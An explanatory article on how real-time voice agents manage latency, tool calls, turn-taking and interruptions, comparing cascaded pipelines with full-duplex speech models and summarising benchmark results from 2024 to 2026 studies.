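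Popoca Moran and colleagues found that a tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in all three agents, more than the difference between any two of them. Pipecat's median wait was 1,807 ms without a tool and 2,811 ms with one. About two-thirds of the two cascades' replies involved a tool, which is a large part of why their waits were so much longer than those in the phone test. Tools also made the slowest replies slower, and in every agent one reply in twenty took more than 4.5 seconds.

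To reduce the delay from tool calls, *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) proposes choosing and running the tool during speech recognition, while the caller is still talking, so that the result is ready when the transcript is. If a caller asks for "a table on Friday at seven, if you have one by the window", the agent can start searching once it hears "seven".

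An agent that restarts its reasoning with each new word may never finish preparing a tool call. *Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the model at intervals, giving it the latest partial transcript and a shared record of completed work. Unfinished work continues while the caller speaks. This cut the mean time to the final response by 36.4% on one benchmark, though its effect on answer quality varied between benchmarks. Because a partial transcript may change, the method suits searches better than payments. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) treats sensitive tool calls as a separate problem for this reason.

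The other common remedy is for the agent to say "one moment" or "let me check". This shortens the silence but not the wait for an answer. GPT-Live made a short sound before a quarter of its replies, and its median time to any sound was 2,126 ms, about 320 ms shorter than its median time to a real answer. Nygate's draft therefore requires testers to report a second timing if the agent starts speaking and then falls silent for more than 150 ms within the first two seconds.

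### Why builders still use cascades

A single speech-to-speech model avoids several of these handoffs, but it isn't always faster than a cascade that streams. When Karpushin's team signalled the end of the caller's speech to each system, a streaming cascade was the fastest at 707 ms, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at 786 ms and two OpenAI speech models. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), one speech-to-speech model produced its first token within about 40 ms on 90% of queries, compared with about 800 ms for Whisper followed by a text model. Whisper does not stream, so that gap reflects the delay in an older kind of cascade.

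Modular cascades also remain in heavy commercial use. Retell, which runs one, handled more than 100 million calls a month by September 2026, according to an OpenAI customer story that Blake summarises.

ElevenLabs built its newest voice product, Eleven Realtime, as a cascade in October 2026, but markets it as a speech-to-speech model. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) explains that a developer sends and receives audio, while the company tunes the recogniser, turn detector, language model and voice to work together. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the stronger version, Max, started speaking after 0.57 seconds on average and answered 98.8% of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions correctly. The cheaper version, Mini, took 0.62 seconds and got 75.9% right. Kim reports that no model on the firm's leaderboard was both faster and more accurate than Max. Artificial Analysis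 tests over a direct internet connection, so callers on a phone line would wait longer.

Those scores illustrate one reason to use a cascade, which lets its builders choose a strong text model for the reasoning. Another reason has been tool use. When Qiu and colleagues surveyed speech models with downloadable weights in March 2026, they found only one, Qwen3-Omni, that could call tools.

Kim's main practical argument is that every step produces text, so a developer can check whether the agent misheard a word or made a bad decision, and software can remove personal details or block a reply before the caller hears it. An operator can also replace parts separately, for example adding a language by changing only the voice or recogniser.

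The text is also a weakness, because the language model receives only what the recogniser wrote down. In one of Popoca Moran and colleagues' recordings, the truck operator starts to ask for 18,000 pesos and corrects this to 18,500. The recogniser dropped the "five hundred" in most of the cascade calls, and of the 12 cascade replies that showed which amount the system had registered, 11 showed 18,000. Every GPT-Live reply that showed an amount showed 18,500. Across all the calls, the cascades misheard about 13% of amounts and GPT-Live about 3%. The team could trace the cascades' mistake to the recogniser using the logged transcripts, but by then the agents had already made their offers.

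## How does an agent know when to speak and when to stop?

In the last section's worked example, the agent spent 500 of its 1,250 ms making sure the caller had finished. The simplest way to do this is with a silence timer. Throughout the call, a small program called a voice activity detector labels each short stretch of audio as speech or not speech. When the caller's speech stops, a timer starts, and if it runs out before the caller speaks again, the agent takes the turn.

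A 700 ms silence timer adds 700 ms to every reply, even to "hello?". The rest of the delay in the example is 750 ms, so the caller would wait 1,450 ms. A 200 ms timer cuts the wait to 950 ms, but the agent then interrupts every caller who pauses longer than 200 ms, as people do when they read out a card number or look up a date. If the agent drafts its reply while the timer runs, the wait is 850 ms with the 700 ms timer and 750 ms with the 200 ms timer. The shorter timer then reduces the wait by only 100 ms and still interrupts callers.

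No timer setting solves the problem, because pauses within a turn are often longer than the gaps between turns. *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 30 hours of recorded conversation. The median gap before a reply that did not overlap the previous turn was 380 ms, while the median pause by a speaker who then carried on was 510 ms. A timer long enough to outlast even half of those pauses would be slower than most of the human replies.

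Developers have tended to accept slow replies. Silence timers of one or two seconds were usual in 2024, according to *Real-time and Continuous Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* (Inoue, Jiang and colleagues). The example settings in OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* use 500 ms.

### Words and intonation

A detector can use what the caller says to tell whether they have paused or finished. "I'd like to fly to" is unfinished no matter how long the silence that follows, while an agent can reply almost immediately to "that's all, thanks." *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) describes two ways to do this. TurnGPT adds a special "turn shift" token to a language model and reads the probability of that token after each word. Commercial agents more often run a small text classifier on the transcript once they detect silence.

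OpenAI offers a version of this as an alternative to its silence timer. A classifier estimates the probability that the caller has finished. If it is high, the agent replies at once, and if it is low, as after a trailing "ummm", the agent waits for a longer timeout. Developers can change the maximum wait by setting how eager the agent should be to reply.

Words alone can mislead an agent because a caller can finish a sentence without finishing their turn. A caller who says "I need to change my booking" may be about to add which one. In *Less can be More*, Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on 5,000 turns from real English calls to banks, insurers, shops and phone companies. They trained the same small classifier seven times, on every combination of three signals: general sound features from a speech recogniser, intonation, and the recognised words. A turn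 was counted as over once the classifier's score had stayed above a threshold for 320 ms.

| Signals | F1 | Turns cut off early (%) | Median delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and intonation | 0.930 | 7.8 | 400 |
| Sound | 0.927 | 9.2 | 440 |
| Sound, intonation and words | 0.909 | 10.7 | 360 |
| Sound and words | 0.875 | 14.6 | 460 |
| Intonation | 0.828 | 25.6 | 960 |
| Intonation and words | 0.747 | 28.5 | 640 |
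| Words | 0.292 | 74.8 | 640 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both early and missed detections:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + early + missed).

When it used sound and intonation, the classifier got 4,349 turns right, cut off about 390 and missed about 260, which gives an F1 score of 8,698 ÷ 9,348 = 0.930.

Adding words to any combination of inputs increased false triggers. With words alone, the classifier fired too early more than five times per turn. Turns in these calls typically lasted 10 or 11 seconds, long enough to contain several complete sentences.

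This result is narrower than it looks. The classifier used the words continuously, so every complete sentence raised its score, whereas a classifier that runs only at pauses ignores most of those moments. Sharon and colleagues note that earlier studies found words helpful when they were used only at pauses, and suggest using them only to block a detection in mid-sentence. Their recogniser also got 13.8% of words wrong. One of the five intonation features was the length of the silence so far, which separated finished from unfinished turns better than pitch did. The best detector in the table is therefore partly a silence timer, though it can shorten its wait when appropriate.

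### Predicting the next two seconds

People start planning a reply before the other person stops talking. A detector that waits for silence cannot do that, but voice activity projection (VAP) is designed to. In *Voice Activity Projection*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) trained a network that uses audio from both speakers to predict, many times a second, who will be talking over the next two seconds. Training needs no human labels because the recording shows who spoke next.

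The network divides the two seconds into four bins of 200, 400, 600 and 800 ms, shorter at the start, where prediction is easier. Each bin counts as speech or silence for each speaker. Two speakers with four bins each give 2⁸ = 256 possible futures, and the network assigns a probability to each.

Earlier models predicted each bin separately, which loses information about how the bins go together. Suppose the caller and the agent each have a 50% chance of speaking in the last bin. This could mean that one or the other will hold the turn, or that both will talk at once half the time. A model that predicts whole futures can distinguish the two cases. A backchannel also has its own pattern, in which the listener speaks briefly in an early bin and the current speaker is still talking in the last. Ekstedt and Skantze's network predicted backchannels better than the bin-by-bin version did (a score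 of 0.72 against 0.69), but it was not significantly better at predicting who would speak after a silence.

An agent needs a simpler number than 256 probabilities. Inoue and colleagues add up each speaker's chance of talking in the first two bins, which cover 600 ms, and convert the two sums into shares. If the agent's chances are 0.5 and 0.8 and the caller's are 0.1 and 0.2, the sums are 1.3 and 0.3, and

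agent's share = e^1.3 ÷ (e^1.3 + e^0.3) = 0.73.

The builder then chooses how high the share must be before the agent speaks. The last two bins give a similar figure for the more distant future. In Inoue and colleagues' example, that figure rose for the next speaker just before the current one stopped.

The main concern was speed. A new frame of audio arrived every 20 ms, but the network took 274 ms to process each one when it used the last 20 seconds of conversation. When it used only the last second, it took 15 ms on an ordinary processor and was no less accurate. Its accuracy was modest. At silences in Japanese travel-agency conversations, it picked the next speaker correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

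### Fourteen detectors on the same conversations

TurnBench, the benchmark Jiang and colleagues built from their 30 hours of recordings, makes it possible to compare these methods. Voice actors in separate booths held 154 conversations of six kinds, including casual chat, arguments and storytelling. Three people labelled each stretch of speech, and the benchmark keeps the labels that at least two of them agreed on.

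It scores how well a system detects the end of a turn without firing during a pause, and how well it detects an interruption without firing on a backchannel or a noise. Recall is the share of real events that the system detects between 250 ms before the event and three seconds after it. The false alarm rate is the share of pauses, or of backchannels and noises, on which the system fires. For systems with an adjustable threshold, the team used a separate set of conversations to choose the setting with the highest recall among those with a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

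The table shows eight of the 14 systems. Recall and false alarms are in per cent, and the delay is the median in milliseconds.

| System | Turn ends: recall | False alarms | Delay | Interruptions: recall | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness threshold | 71.8 | 63.2 | −117 | 99.6 | 44.5 | 123 |
| OpenAI, silence timer | 95.5 | 52.5 | 282 | 99.0 | 45.8 | 184 |
| OpenAI, meaning-based | 30.3 | 1.8 | 793 | 48.4 | 27.1 | 196 |
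| Kyutai's detector | 77.3 | 5.9 | 1,007 | 89.8 | 8.1 | 559 |
| Smart Turn v3 | 75.2 | 4.7 | 1,017 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 159 |
| VAP | 84.5 | 5.5 | 368 | 94.5 | 10.7 | 994 |
| WavLM-Large | 80.0 | 5.4 | 1,076 | 86.8 | 5.4 | 1,412 |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7 | 2.2 | 1,234 | – | – | – |

OpenAI's silence timer detected nearly every turn end but also fired on half of the pauses. OpenAI's meaning-based mode almost never fired on a pause but missed 70% of turn ends. Among the systems that stayed near the false alarm limit, VAP performed best. It detected 84.5% of turn ends with a median delay of 368 ms, and 94.5% of interruptions with a median delay of 994 ms.

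The recordings contain about one pause for every two turn ends. In a call with 20 caller turns and the same mix, VAP would miss about three endings, each leaving the caller waiting for a backup timer, and would cut in on a pause in roughly every second call. The 368 ms covers only the time to the decision, so an agent that had not already drafted a reply would need more time to produce one. Gemini's delay is not comparable with the others because Gemini Live is a speech model that decides internally when to talk, and its figure includes network time and the time to produce the reply.

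The people in the recordings were much faster. In smooth handovers, the next speaker started a median of 151 ms before the current one finished. This is an unusually fast standard, since 64% of the handovers in TurnBench began with overlapping speech, compared with 43% in a well-known collection of phone calls.

The systems that reacted to possible interruptions within 200 ms either stopped for almost half of the backchannels and noises or missed most of the real interruptions, because interruptions and backchannels start out sounding alike. VAP takes almost a second to react, which lets it hear enough to tell them apart. That delay may be tolerable, because people in the recordings who gave way to an interruption kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds first.

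TurnBench probably overstates how well VAP would work as a product. The team trained the models for which it had training code, presumably including VAP, on another 104 hours of similarly labelled conversation, but tested commercial tools as supplied. All the speech is English recorded in a studio, not over a phone line. Every system also falsely detected more interruptions in casual chat, where backchannels are common, than in arguments.

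### Acting before the interruption is complete

A caller who interrupts with a long sentence usually makes the point early. If the caller says "wait, can you make that Friday instead, because I've got a meeting on Thursday", the agent has reason to stop talking by "Friday instead". *HiThink Turn* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea for use in a cascade.

HiThink Turn is an adapted speech recogniser. Every 240 ms it outputs the caller's words so far and one of six labels: noise, unfinished speech, finished speech that needs no answer, finished speech that needs one, backchannel, or interruption. It also takes as input whether the agent is speaking, because the same request calls for a reply if the agent is silent but counts as an interruption if the agent is talking. On one test, the detector took the turn during 23% of pauses with this input and 34% without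 it.

To make training examples of interruptions, the team had a language model read each caller's request phrase by phrase and mark the earliest point at which it was clear that the caller wanted a response. The recording up to that point became the example.

Chen and colleagues then compared two rules on the same detector outputs, using interruptions from Full-Duplex-Bench, a public set of tests for overlapping speech. An agent that acted only on finished requests responded to 89% of the interruptions and took a mean of 3.380 seconds to decide. An agent that also acted on the interruption label responded to 98% and took a mean of 1.322 seconds, 61% less. Both means cover only the successful cases. The 3.380 seconds mostly reflects how long the test callers kept talking, so acting on the interruption label would presumably save much less time when a caller just says "stop".

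SoulX-Duplug, another detector in the comparison, was faster than HiThink Turn. It stopped the agent in 0.45 seconds but responded to only 77% of the interruptions. HiThink Turn had trouble with voices that were not addressing the agent. The agent kept its turn in 87% of cases when the user spoke to somebody else and in 60% when there was speech in the background.

### From the caller's voice to the agent's silence

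To handle an interruption, the agent has to remove its own voice from the incoming sound, detect speech, decide whether the speech is an interruption, stop talking, correct its record of the conversation, and produce a new reply.

Its own voice comes back when, for instance, a caller's speakerphone plays it into the microphone. An echo canceller removes it using a copy of everything the agent has sent. The software estimates the echo as a weighted sum of recent output,

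estimated echo = w₁ × (sound sent 1 sample ago) + w₂ × (sound sent 2 samples ago) + …,

and subtracts this from what arrives. While the caller is silent, anything left over is an error, so the software keeps adjusting the weights to shrink it. An echo that returns within 200 ms on a phone line with 8,000 samples a second needs up to 1,600 weights. When the agent and the caller talk at once, the caller's voice is left over too, and the software has to stop adjusting or it will learn to remove the caller.

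If some echo gets through, the agent may stop after a few words for no apparent reason, or answer its own sentence. If the canceller removes too much, the caller's first words are lost and the caller has to interrupt again. Phones usually cancel some echo themselves. TurnBench does not test echo cancellation because its speakers are in separate booths, so its results are little evidence of how an agent would handle a caller on a speakerphone in a kitchen.

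Next, the agent has to detect that somebody is speaking. *TASTE2* (2026) describes an agent that reacts as soon as its detector switches from silence to voice, before any speech recognition. By default, Pipecat waits for 0.2 seconds of speech and LiveKit for 0.5 seconds. A short wait makes the agent easy to interrupt, but a cough or the sound of a door can also stop it. Raising the volume needed to trigger the detector helps in a noisy room, but the agent may then talk over a soft-spoken caller.

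Whether an agent should stop talking depends on what it hears. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) lists four cases: a real interruption, a backchannel such as "uh-huh", a remark to someone else in the room, and background speech. The agent should stop only for the interruption, but plain speech detection treats all four alike. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes two ways to filter out bystanders' speech: a detector tuned to the caller's own voice and a language model that checks whether the words are relevant.

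Popoca Moran and colleagues tested this with their three freight agents by playing "ajá" and similar backchannels while the agents were talking. Pipecat stopped at 26 of 28 backchannels and LiveKit at 21 of 22. They then stayed silent for a median of 2.1 and 3.3 seconds respectively, long enough for the caller to wonder whether the line had dropped. GPT-Live, the speech-to-speech model, stopped at 20 of 29. But it also stopped at 13 of 29 comparable moments when no backchannel was played, because it tends to pause for about a second mid-reply, so it is unclear how many of its stops the backchannels caused.

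To stop talking, an agent must stop generating speech and discard the audio it has not yet played. Synthesisers produce audio faster than it plays, so several seconds may be waiting, and an agent that does not discard them will keep talking. The agent in *TASTE2* closes its connection to the speech generator, discards the unplayed audio, resets its interruption signal and opens a new connection for the next reply. *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) describes a voice model trained to fall silent on an interruption signal, and reports that less speech got through after the signal when the software also forced silence.

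Popoca Moran and colleagues found that all three agents nearly always stopped for real interruptions. The median time to stop was 344 ms for Pipecat, 878 ms for LiveKit and 1,242 ms for GPT-Live, and the last two times include a trip over the internet. When an agent is slow to stop, it and the caller talk over each other for a second or so, and the caller may give up or start the sentence again.

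### What the caller heard

When a caller interrupts, the conversation record needs trimming because the language model has often already written its whole reply. Otherwise, a caller who asks "what was that last thing?" could get an answer about something the agent never said aloud. The record also needs trimming after a discarded draft.

OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, another developer guide, explains how this works for its speech models. On phone connections and on browser calls that use the WebRTC standard, OpenAI's server tracks how much audio has played and removes the rest from the record. Over a WebSocket connection, the developer's software has to stop playback and tell the server how many milliseconds played. The server can cut the audio at that point, but it cannot match text to audio precisely enough to cut the transcript in the same place, so it deletes the transcript. The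 model keeps the audio the caller heard, but the developer loses the text.

Even an exact cut can mislead because of the delay on the line. Suppose the delay is 100 ms each way and the detector needs 200 ms of speech. When the caller starts to say "ok", the last sound they have heard left the agent 100 ms earlier. The agent reacts 300 ms after the caller starts. By then it has sent 400 ms of speech, more than a word at normal speed, that the caller had not heard when they decided to speak.

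Much larger errors occur when the record isn't trimmed at all. In one of Popoca Moran and colleagues' Pipecat calls, the truck operator had asked for 18,000 pesos, and the agent began, "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen…". The recording played an "ok" over it. The agent stopped talking, registered an agreement at 16,500 pesos and hung up. Only the opening of its message had been audible, but its log held the whole message, which ended by asking whether they were agreed on the amount and conditions. In the language model's input, the "ok" therefore appeared to answer that question.

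Backchannels led to the same mistake three times in Pipecat's 15 calls and twice in LiveKit's 15, but never with GPT-Live. Counting every cause, the agents registered a deal that the operator had not accepted in 5 of Pipecat's 12 agreements, 7 of LiveKit's 13 and 1 of GPT-Live's 10. The samples are small, and all the agents ran on default settings, which a careful operator would change. A caller in this position would notice only that the agent ended the call early, and might learn the price later.

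### Picking up the thread

When a caller really interrupts, the agent should respond to what they said and return to the task. If a backchannel stopped it by mistake, it should finish its sentence. Tang, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *IHBench*, using 428 interruptions in simulated customer-service conversations. They gave 27 model configurations the conversation up to the interruption and had a language model judge the replies.

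Backchannels such as "mm-hm" were among the hardest cases for the models, though they are the easiest for a person. OpenAI's audio models carried on correctly in only 7 to 31% of cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did so in 62 to 68%, but the newer Gemini 3 models in only 13 to 32%. The standard was strict, since a model failed if it repeated a few words or acknowledged the "mm-hm", which people often do too. Other failures were clearer, such as restarting the whole explanation or jumping to a different stage of the task.

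Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, looked at interruptions that change the task, such as a new budget or a dietary restriction. They found three common mistakes:

- The model acknowledges the change and then ignores it. In one example, an assistant accepted that the user was avoiding caffeine and recommended a drink that contained it.
- The model forgets an earlier instruction. One assistant gave times in two time zones as asked, then dropped one of them after a second interruption.
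- The model answers only the interruption and abandons the original request.

The best of four commercial voice models, Grok Voice Agent, met every requirement in 48.5% of 200 interrupted conversations, and the worst, a Gemini 2.5 model, in 16.5%. These figures overstate how often interruptions go wrong in ordinary use, because the test cases came from conversations in which an automatic check had already flagged a failure by one of the models.

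Modi and colleagues isolated the effect of the interruption in 48 of the conversations by waiting until the models had finished speaking to give them the same new information. Failures fell by 40%, from 92 to 55, so most of the errors would have happened anyway, but a large share came from receiving the change mid-reply. These interruption errors are also the hardest for a caller to catch because, unlike an agent that talks over people, one that says "got it" and books the old date sounds as if it has understood.

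## How can one model listen and speak at the same time?

A cascade needs one component to judge whether the caller has finished and another to handle interruptions. A full-duplex model does both itself. It processes the caller's audio continuously, even while talking, and chooses many times a second whether to speak or stay quiet.

Early speech-to-speech products could not listen and speak at the same time. ChatGPT's first voice feature was a cascade, with an average delay of 2.8 seconds using GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds using GPT-4, according to OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of GPT-4o. GPT-4o handled audio in a single model, and OpenAI put its delay at 320 ms on average and 232 ms at best. The voice mode built on it was still half-duplex, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that it relied on silence to detect the end of a turn. The 320 ms presumably excludes the wait for silence,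 since the example timer in OpenAI's developer guide is 500 ms.

### Turning sound into tokens

A language model extends a sequence of tokens, so one way to make it speak is to have it write tokens that stand for sound. A neural audio codec has an encoder that compresses each short frame of audio into a few of these tokens, which are whole numbers, and a decoder that turns them back into sound. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Mimi, a codec from Kyutai that uses eight tokens for each 80 ms frame, ordered from coarse to fine.

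Each token is the position of an entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. The first token picks the entry closest to the frame's sound, the second picks the entry closest to what the first left out, and so on. Engineers call this residual vector quantization. Real entries are long lists of numbers, but the method works the same way with single numbers. Suppose the frame's value is 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The closest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the closest is 2, which leaves 0.3, and a third codebook with −0.3, 0 and 0.3 covers the rest. With three entries each, these three codebooks can describe 27 different values.

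Eight tokens per frame come to 100 tokens a second for each speaker. A language model would struggle to read them one by one, so the software looks up a learned list of numbers E for each token and adds the eight lists together:

input for one frame = E₁(token 1) + E₂(token 2) + … + E₈(token 8).

The model then takes one step per frame. Several newer models use tokens only for their own voice and take the caller's side as numerical features directly from a speech encoder like those used in streaming recognisers.

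### Moshi's parallel streams

Kyutai's Moshi, from 2024, was the first full-duplex speech-to-speech conversational model, according to NAVER LABS Europe (2026). The model that Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, in *Moshi*, introduced runs 17 streams of tokens side by side. Eight carry the caller's sound, eight carry its own sound, and one carries the text of what it is saying. Every 80 ms it repeats the same steps:

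1. The codec converts the caller's latest 80 ms of sound into eight tokens.
2. The model combines them with its own recent text and audio tokens.
3. It writes one text token.
4. A smaller network attached to it writes eight audio tokens, which the codec turns into the agent's next 80 ms of sound.

This invented exchange shows the streams over six frames. A real model would take longer to react.

| Frame | Caller's sound | Agent's text | Agent's sound |
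|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | End of "Friday" | Padding | Silence |
| 2 | Silence | Padding | Silence |
| 3 | Silence | "Which" | Start of "which" |
| 4 | Silence | Padding | Rest of "which" |
| 5 | Start of "wait" | "time" | Start of "time" |
| 6 | Rest of "wait" | Padding | Silence |

Most of the text stream is padding because speech has more frames than text tokens. Five English words take about two seconds to say, which is 25 frames but only about seven tokens. Défossez and colleagues call the text stream an "inner monologue". Writing each word alongside its sound lets the model draw on what it learned from text.

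Nothing in these streams marks whose turn it is. The model generates silence like any other sound, and it starts talking when speech becomes a more likely continuation than more silence. Interruptions and backchannels therefore need no separate mechanism. The drawback, as Chen, He and colleagues point out, is that engineers have no explicit turn-taking decision to inspect or constrain.

Défossez and colleagues put Moshi's theoretical delay at 160 ms, one 80 ms frame plus a one-frame lag before the finer audio tokens, and its delay in practice at about 200 ms. Two tables published in 2026, both based on a public benchmark for overlapping speech, list delays of 265 and 615 ms. In both, Moshi also took the turn in at least 98% of the pauses where it should have waited, and an agent that treats every pause as the end of a turn will naturally respond quickly.

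*How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another risk of adding the caller's sound to the model's own stream, as Moshi does. It compares two versions of one model, one that merged the two speakers' streams at every step and one that kept the caller's speech in a separate memory the model could consult. The merged version answered spoken questions better. But if it failed to stop when interrupted, the caller's words mixed with its own unfinished sentence, and the rest of the reply could become incoherent. The version with separate memory mostly avoided this.

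### Converting a model that takes turns

Full-duplex training needs recordings with each speaker on a separate channel, because overlapping speech is hard to separate in a single mixed track. Such recordings are scarce. Moshi's developers started with 7 million hours of ordinary transcribed audio, according to Chen, He and colleagues. They then added recordings in which software had worked out who was speaking, 2,000 hours of phone calls from the Fisher collection, and more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue.

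Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*, found a cheaper route. They took capable half-duplex models and retrained them on a few hundred hours of audio. Their starting point is that the same formula describes both kinds of conversation:

Pr(all replies | all input) = the product, over every step i, of Pr(replyᵢ | inputᵢ, everything before step i).

A full-duplex model works in steps of a short chunk of audio, such as 80 ms, instead of the whole turn that a half-duplex model uses. At each step, a converted model receives the caller's newest chunk and its own previous chunk of speech, and generates the next chunk of speech or silence.

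The original audio encoder, like Whisper's, relies on later sound. To convert the model, the team first trained a streaming copy of the encoder to produce nearly the same output without that later sound. They then cut ordinary dialogues into chunks and trained the whole model on them, with special tokens for starting and interrupting a reply.

Those tokens are rare. A minute of conversation has 750 chunks of 80 ms, and only a handful contain a change of speaker, so a model could be right nearly all the time by never predicting a change. The team therefore made errors on the special tokens count 20 times as much as errors on words, and errors on padding one-twentieth as much. When they weighted all errors equally in one model, its take-over rate (the share of finished turns after which it took the turn) fell from 100% to 62%.

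The table shows how chunk length affected their conversion of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni model. VoiceBench gives answers to spoken questions and instructions a score out of 100.

| Chunk (ms) | Mean delay before replying (ms) | Pauses in which it waited (%) | VoiceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 521 | 21.3 | 70.1 |
| 160 | 539 | 19.0 | 67.8 |
| 320 | 710 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| 640 | 1,010 | 55.1 | 71.3 |
| 1,040 | 1,380 | 61.6 | 73.0 |
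| Original half-duplex model | – | – | 86.8 |

Short chunks made the model quick to respond but prone to interrupting. Most of the loss in answer quality came from the conversion itself, and short chunks added little to it. With 80 ms chunks, the score for following instructions fell from 80.7 to 37.2 and the score for reasoning from 87.5 to 64.5, while the score for factual questions in various dialects fell by only four points. An agent like this might still answer correctly but fail to follow an instruction to be brief or to omit something.

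Chang and colleagues attribute much of the delay to speech synthesis, but part of it must come from the training examples. Because suitable recordings are hard to find, they assembled conversations from separate turns, with the user interrupting at half of the transitions. They placed the signal to reply 640 ms after the user's last sound, though the model often answered sooner than its examples. The computation for each 80 ms chunk took 57 ms on one high-end graphics processor, so the model kept pace with the call. It has to keep computing through silences because it is always listening.

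Conversion also makes full-duplex agents easier to build, because anyone can download Qwen3-Omni. The team notes that natural, fast conversation could aid impersonation and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access).

### Separating when to speak from what to say

A model that writes one text token per 80 ms frame can produce at most 12.5 tokens a second, which is enough for speech but leaves no room to reason before answering. In *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion*, Chen, Ku and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the gap between full-duplex and half-duplex models to this limit. They also argue that training one stream on both timing and meaning dilutes the meaning.

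The Diffuplex model uses the same network in two ways. Every 80 ms, it chooses whether to listen, start speaking, keep speaking or stop. When it chooses to start, it writes the reply by discrete diffusion. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time from left to right, whereas a diffusion model begins with a block of random tokens, 256 in this case, and revises the whole block repeatedly. On each pass, it keeps the tokens it is confident about and randomises the rest again. Diffuplex settled an average of 13 tokens per pass in a test with reasoning switched on. To start talking early, it fixes the first eight tokens after at most four passes and sends them to a speech synthesiser, then finishes the rest while those words play.

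Diffuplex scored 82.3 on VoiceBench in full-duplex use. When it received complete spoken requests, it scored 84.1 without reasoning first and 86.9 with reasoning. The loss of 1.8 points from the score without reasoning is far smaller than the 17 points D2 lost at its shortest chunk, though the two projects began with different models and Chang and colleagues used only the first 200 questions of each part of the test.

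Separating the two jobs did not solve timing. When its training data included the Fisher phone calls, Diffuplex replied in 396 ms but took the turn in 68% of synthetic test pauses. Without those calls, it replied in 536 ms and took the turn in 38% of the pauses. People on those calls respond quickly and overlap often, and a model that copies their pace without their judgement interrupts callers who are still thinking. More real phone recordings would therefore help only if the model also learned to tell a pause from the end of a turn.

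Chen, He and colleagues separate timing from content with rules. They froze Qwen3-Omni's language model and trained a small set of added parameters, which took about 30 hours on one processor. Every 80 ms, the system writes one token, which is either a piece of a word or a timing signal. A small program limits its options:

- While the agent is silent, it can only stay silent or take the turn.
- While it is speaking, it can write the next piece of a word, pause or yield the turn.
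- During a pause, it makes no choice until the pause has run its course.

The program sets the probability of any forbidden token to zero before a token is chosen. Suppose that during a silence the model gives staying silent a probability of 0.5, taking the turn 0.3 and a stray word 0.2. The program rules out the word, and the other two probabilities become 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. An engineer can see exactly when the agent took the turn and how likely that choice was, which isn't possible from Moshi's streams, but still can't see why the model made the choice. Among the open-source systems the team compared, theirs was the least likely to cut in during a pause.

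### Rewarding good timing

Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next token in a recording. This teaches timing poorly, because a reply that starts half a second late can still match the recording token by token for most of its length. During training, the model also predicts each token from a correct history, whereas on a live call it has to continue from its own mistakes. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026), a Kyutai paper from June, suggests these as possible causes of the long silences, mistimed turns and missing backchannels in earlier full-duplex models.

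Kyutai's remedy is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of its behaviour. Starting from Moshi or PersonaPlex, an NVIDIA model based on it, the team rewarded good behaviour in four situations: pauses, turn changes, backchannels and interruptions. Their method, GRPO, generates several continuations of the same conversation and scores each one against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

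If four continuations earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for waiting through a pause, their average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The first two continuations get an advantage of +1 and become more likely, and the other two get −1 and become less likely.

A model trained only on timing could score perfectly while talking nonsense, so Kyutai added a reward from a language model that scores the quality of the reply. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites ASPIRin, a project which found that rewarding timing through the model's ordinary tokens can make its replies less meaningful. ASPIRin avoids this by reducing each choice to speech or silence before applying the reward. The 2026 paper's own method, DuplexPO, keeps all the tokens but updates the model only on short windows where timing matters.

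### A separate channel for tools

An agent that books a table has to call software as well as talk. NVIDIA's NemotronLabs VoiceChat, an open model released in July (NVIDIA, 2026), uses a separate output channel for each. Its language model receives the caller's sound as features every 80 ms and writes the words it will say to one channel and tool calls to the other. According to *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), the tool channel normally contains padding. When the model needs a tool, it writes a start marker, the tool's name and inputs, and an end marker. The software runs the tool and puts the result into the same channel, and the model then carries on speaking or calls another tool.

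Developers can write a filler message for each tool, long enough to cover the usual wait. The model has not learned to hold a real conversation during that time. In its training examples, silence replaces the caller's audio for the length of the tool call.

NVIDIA's *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI* reports a delay of 448 ms before replies and 480 ms after interruptions. The model took the turn after 82% of finished turns. After the other 18%, the caller would have waited longer or heard nothing. Chang and colleagues measured 584 ms for the same model. NVIDIA added a simple backup that monitors speech and silence and forces the model to start or stop when it misses a cue. Full-duplex design has therefore not entirely removed the need for an external turn detector.

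The model scored 82.5% on tool selection, but the paper lists giving tools the right inputs and completing the whole task as areas for improvement. NVIDIA recommends at most five tools per session and warns that the model may be weaker than the text model it was built from in knowledge, instruction-following and safety.

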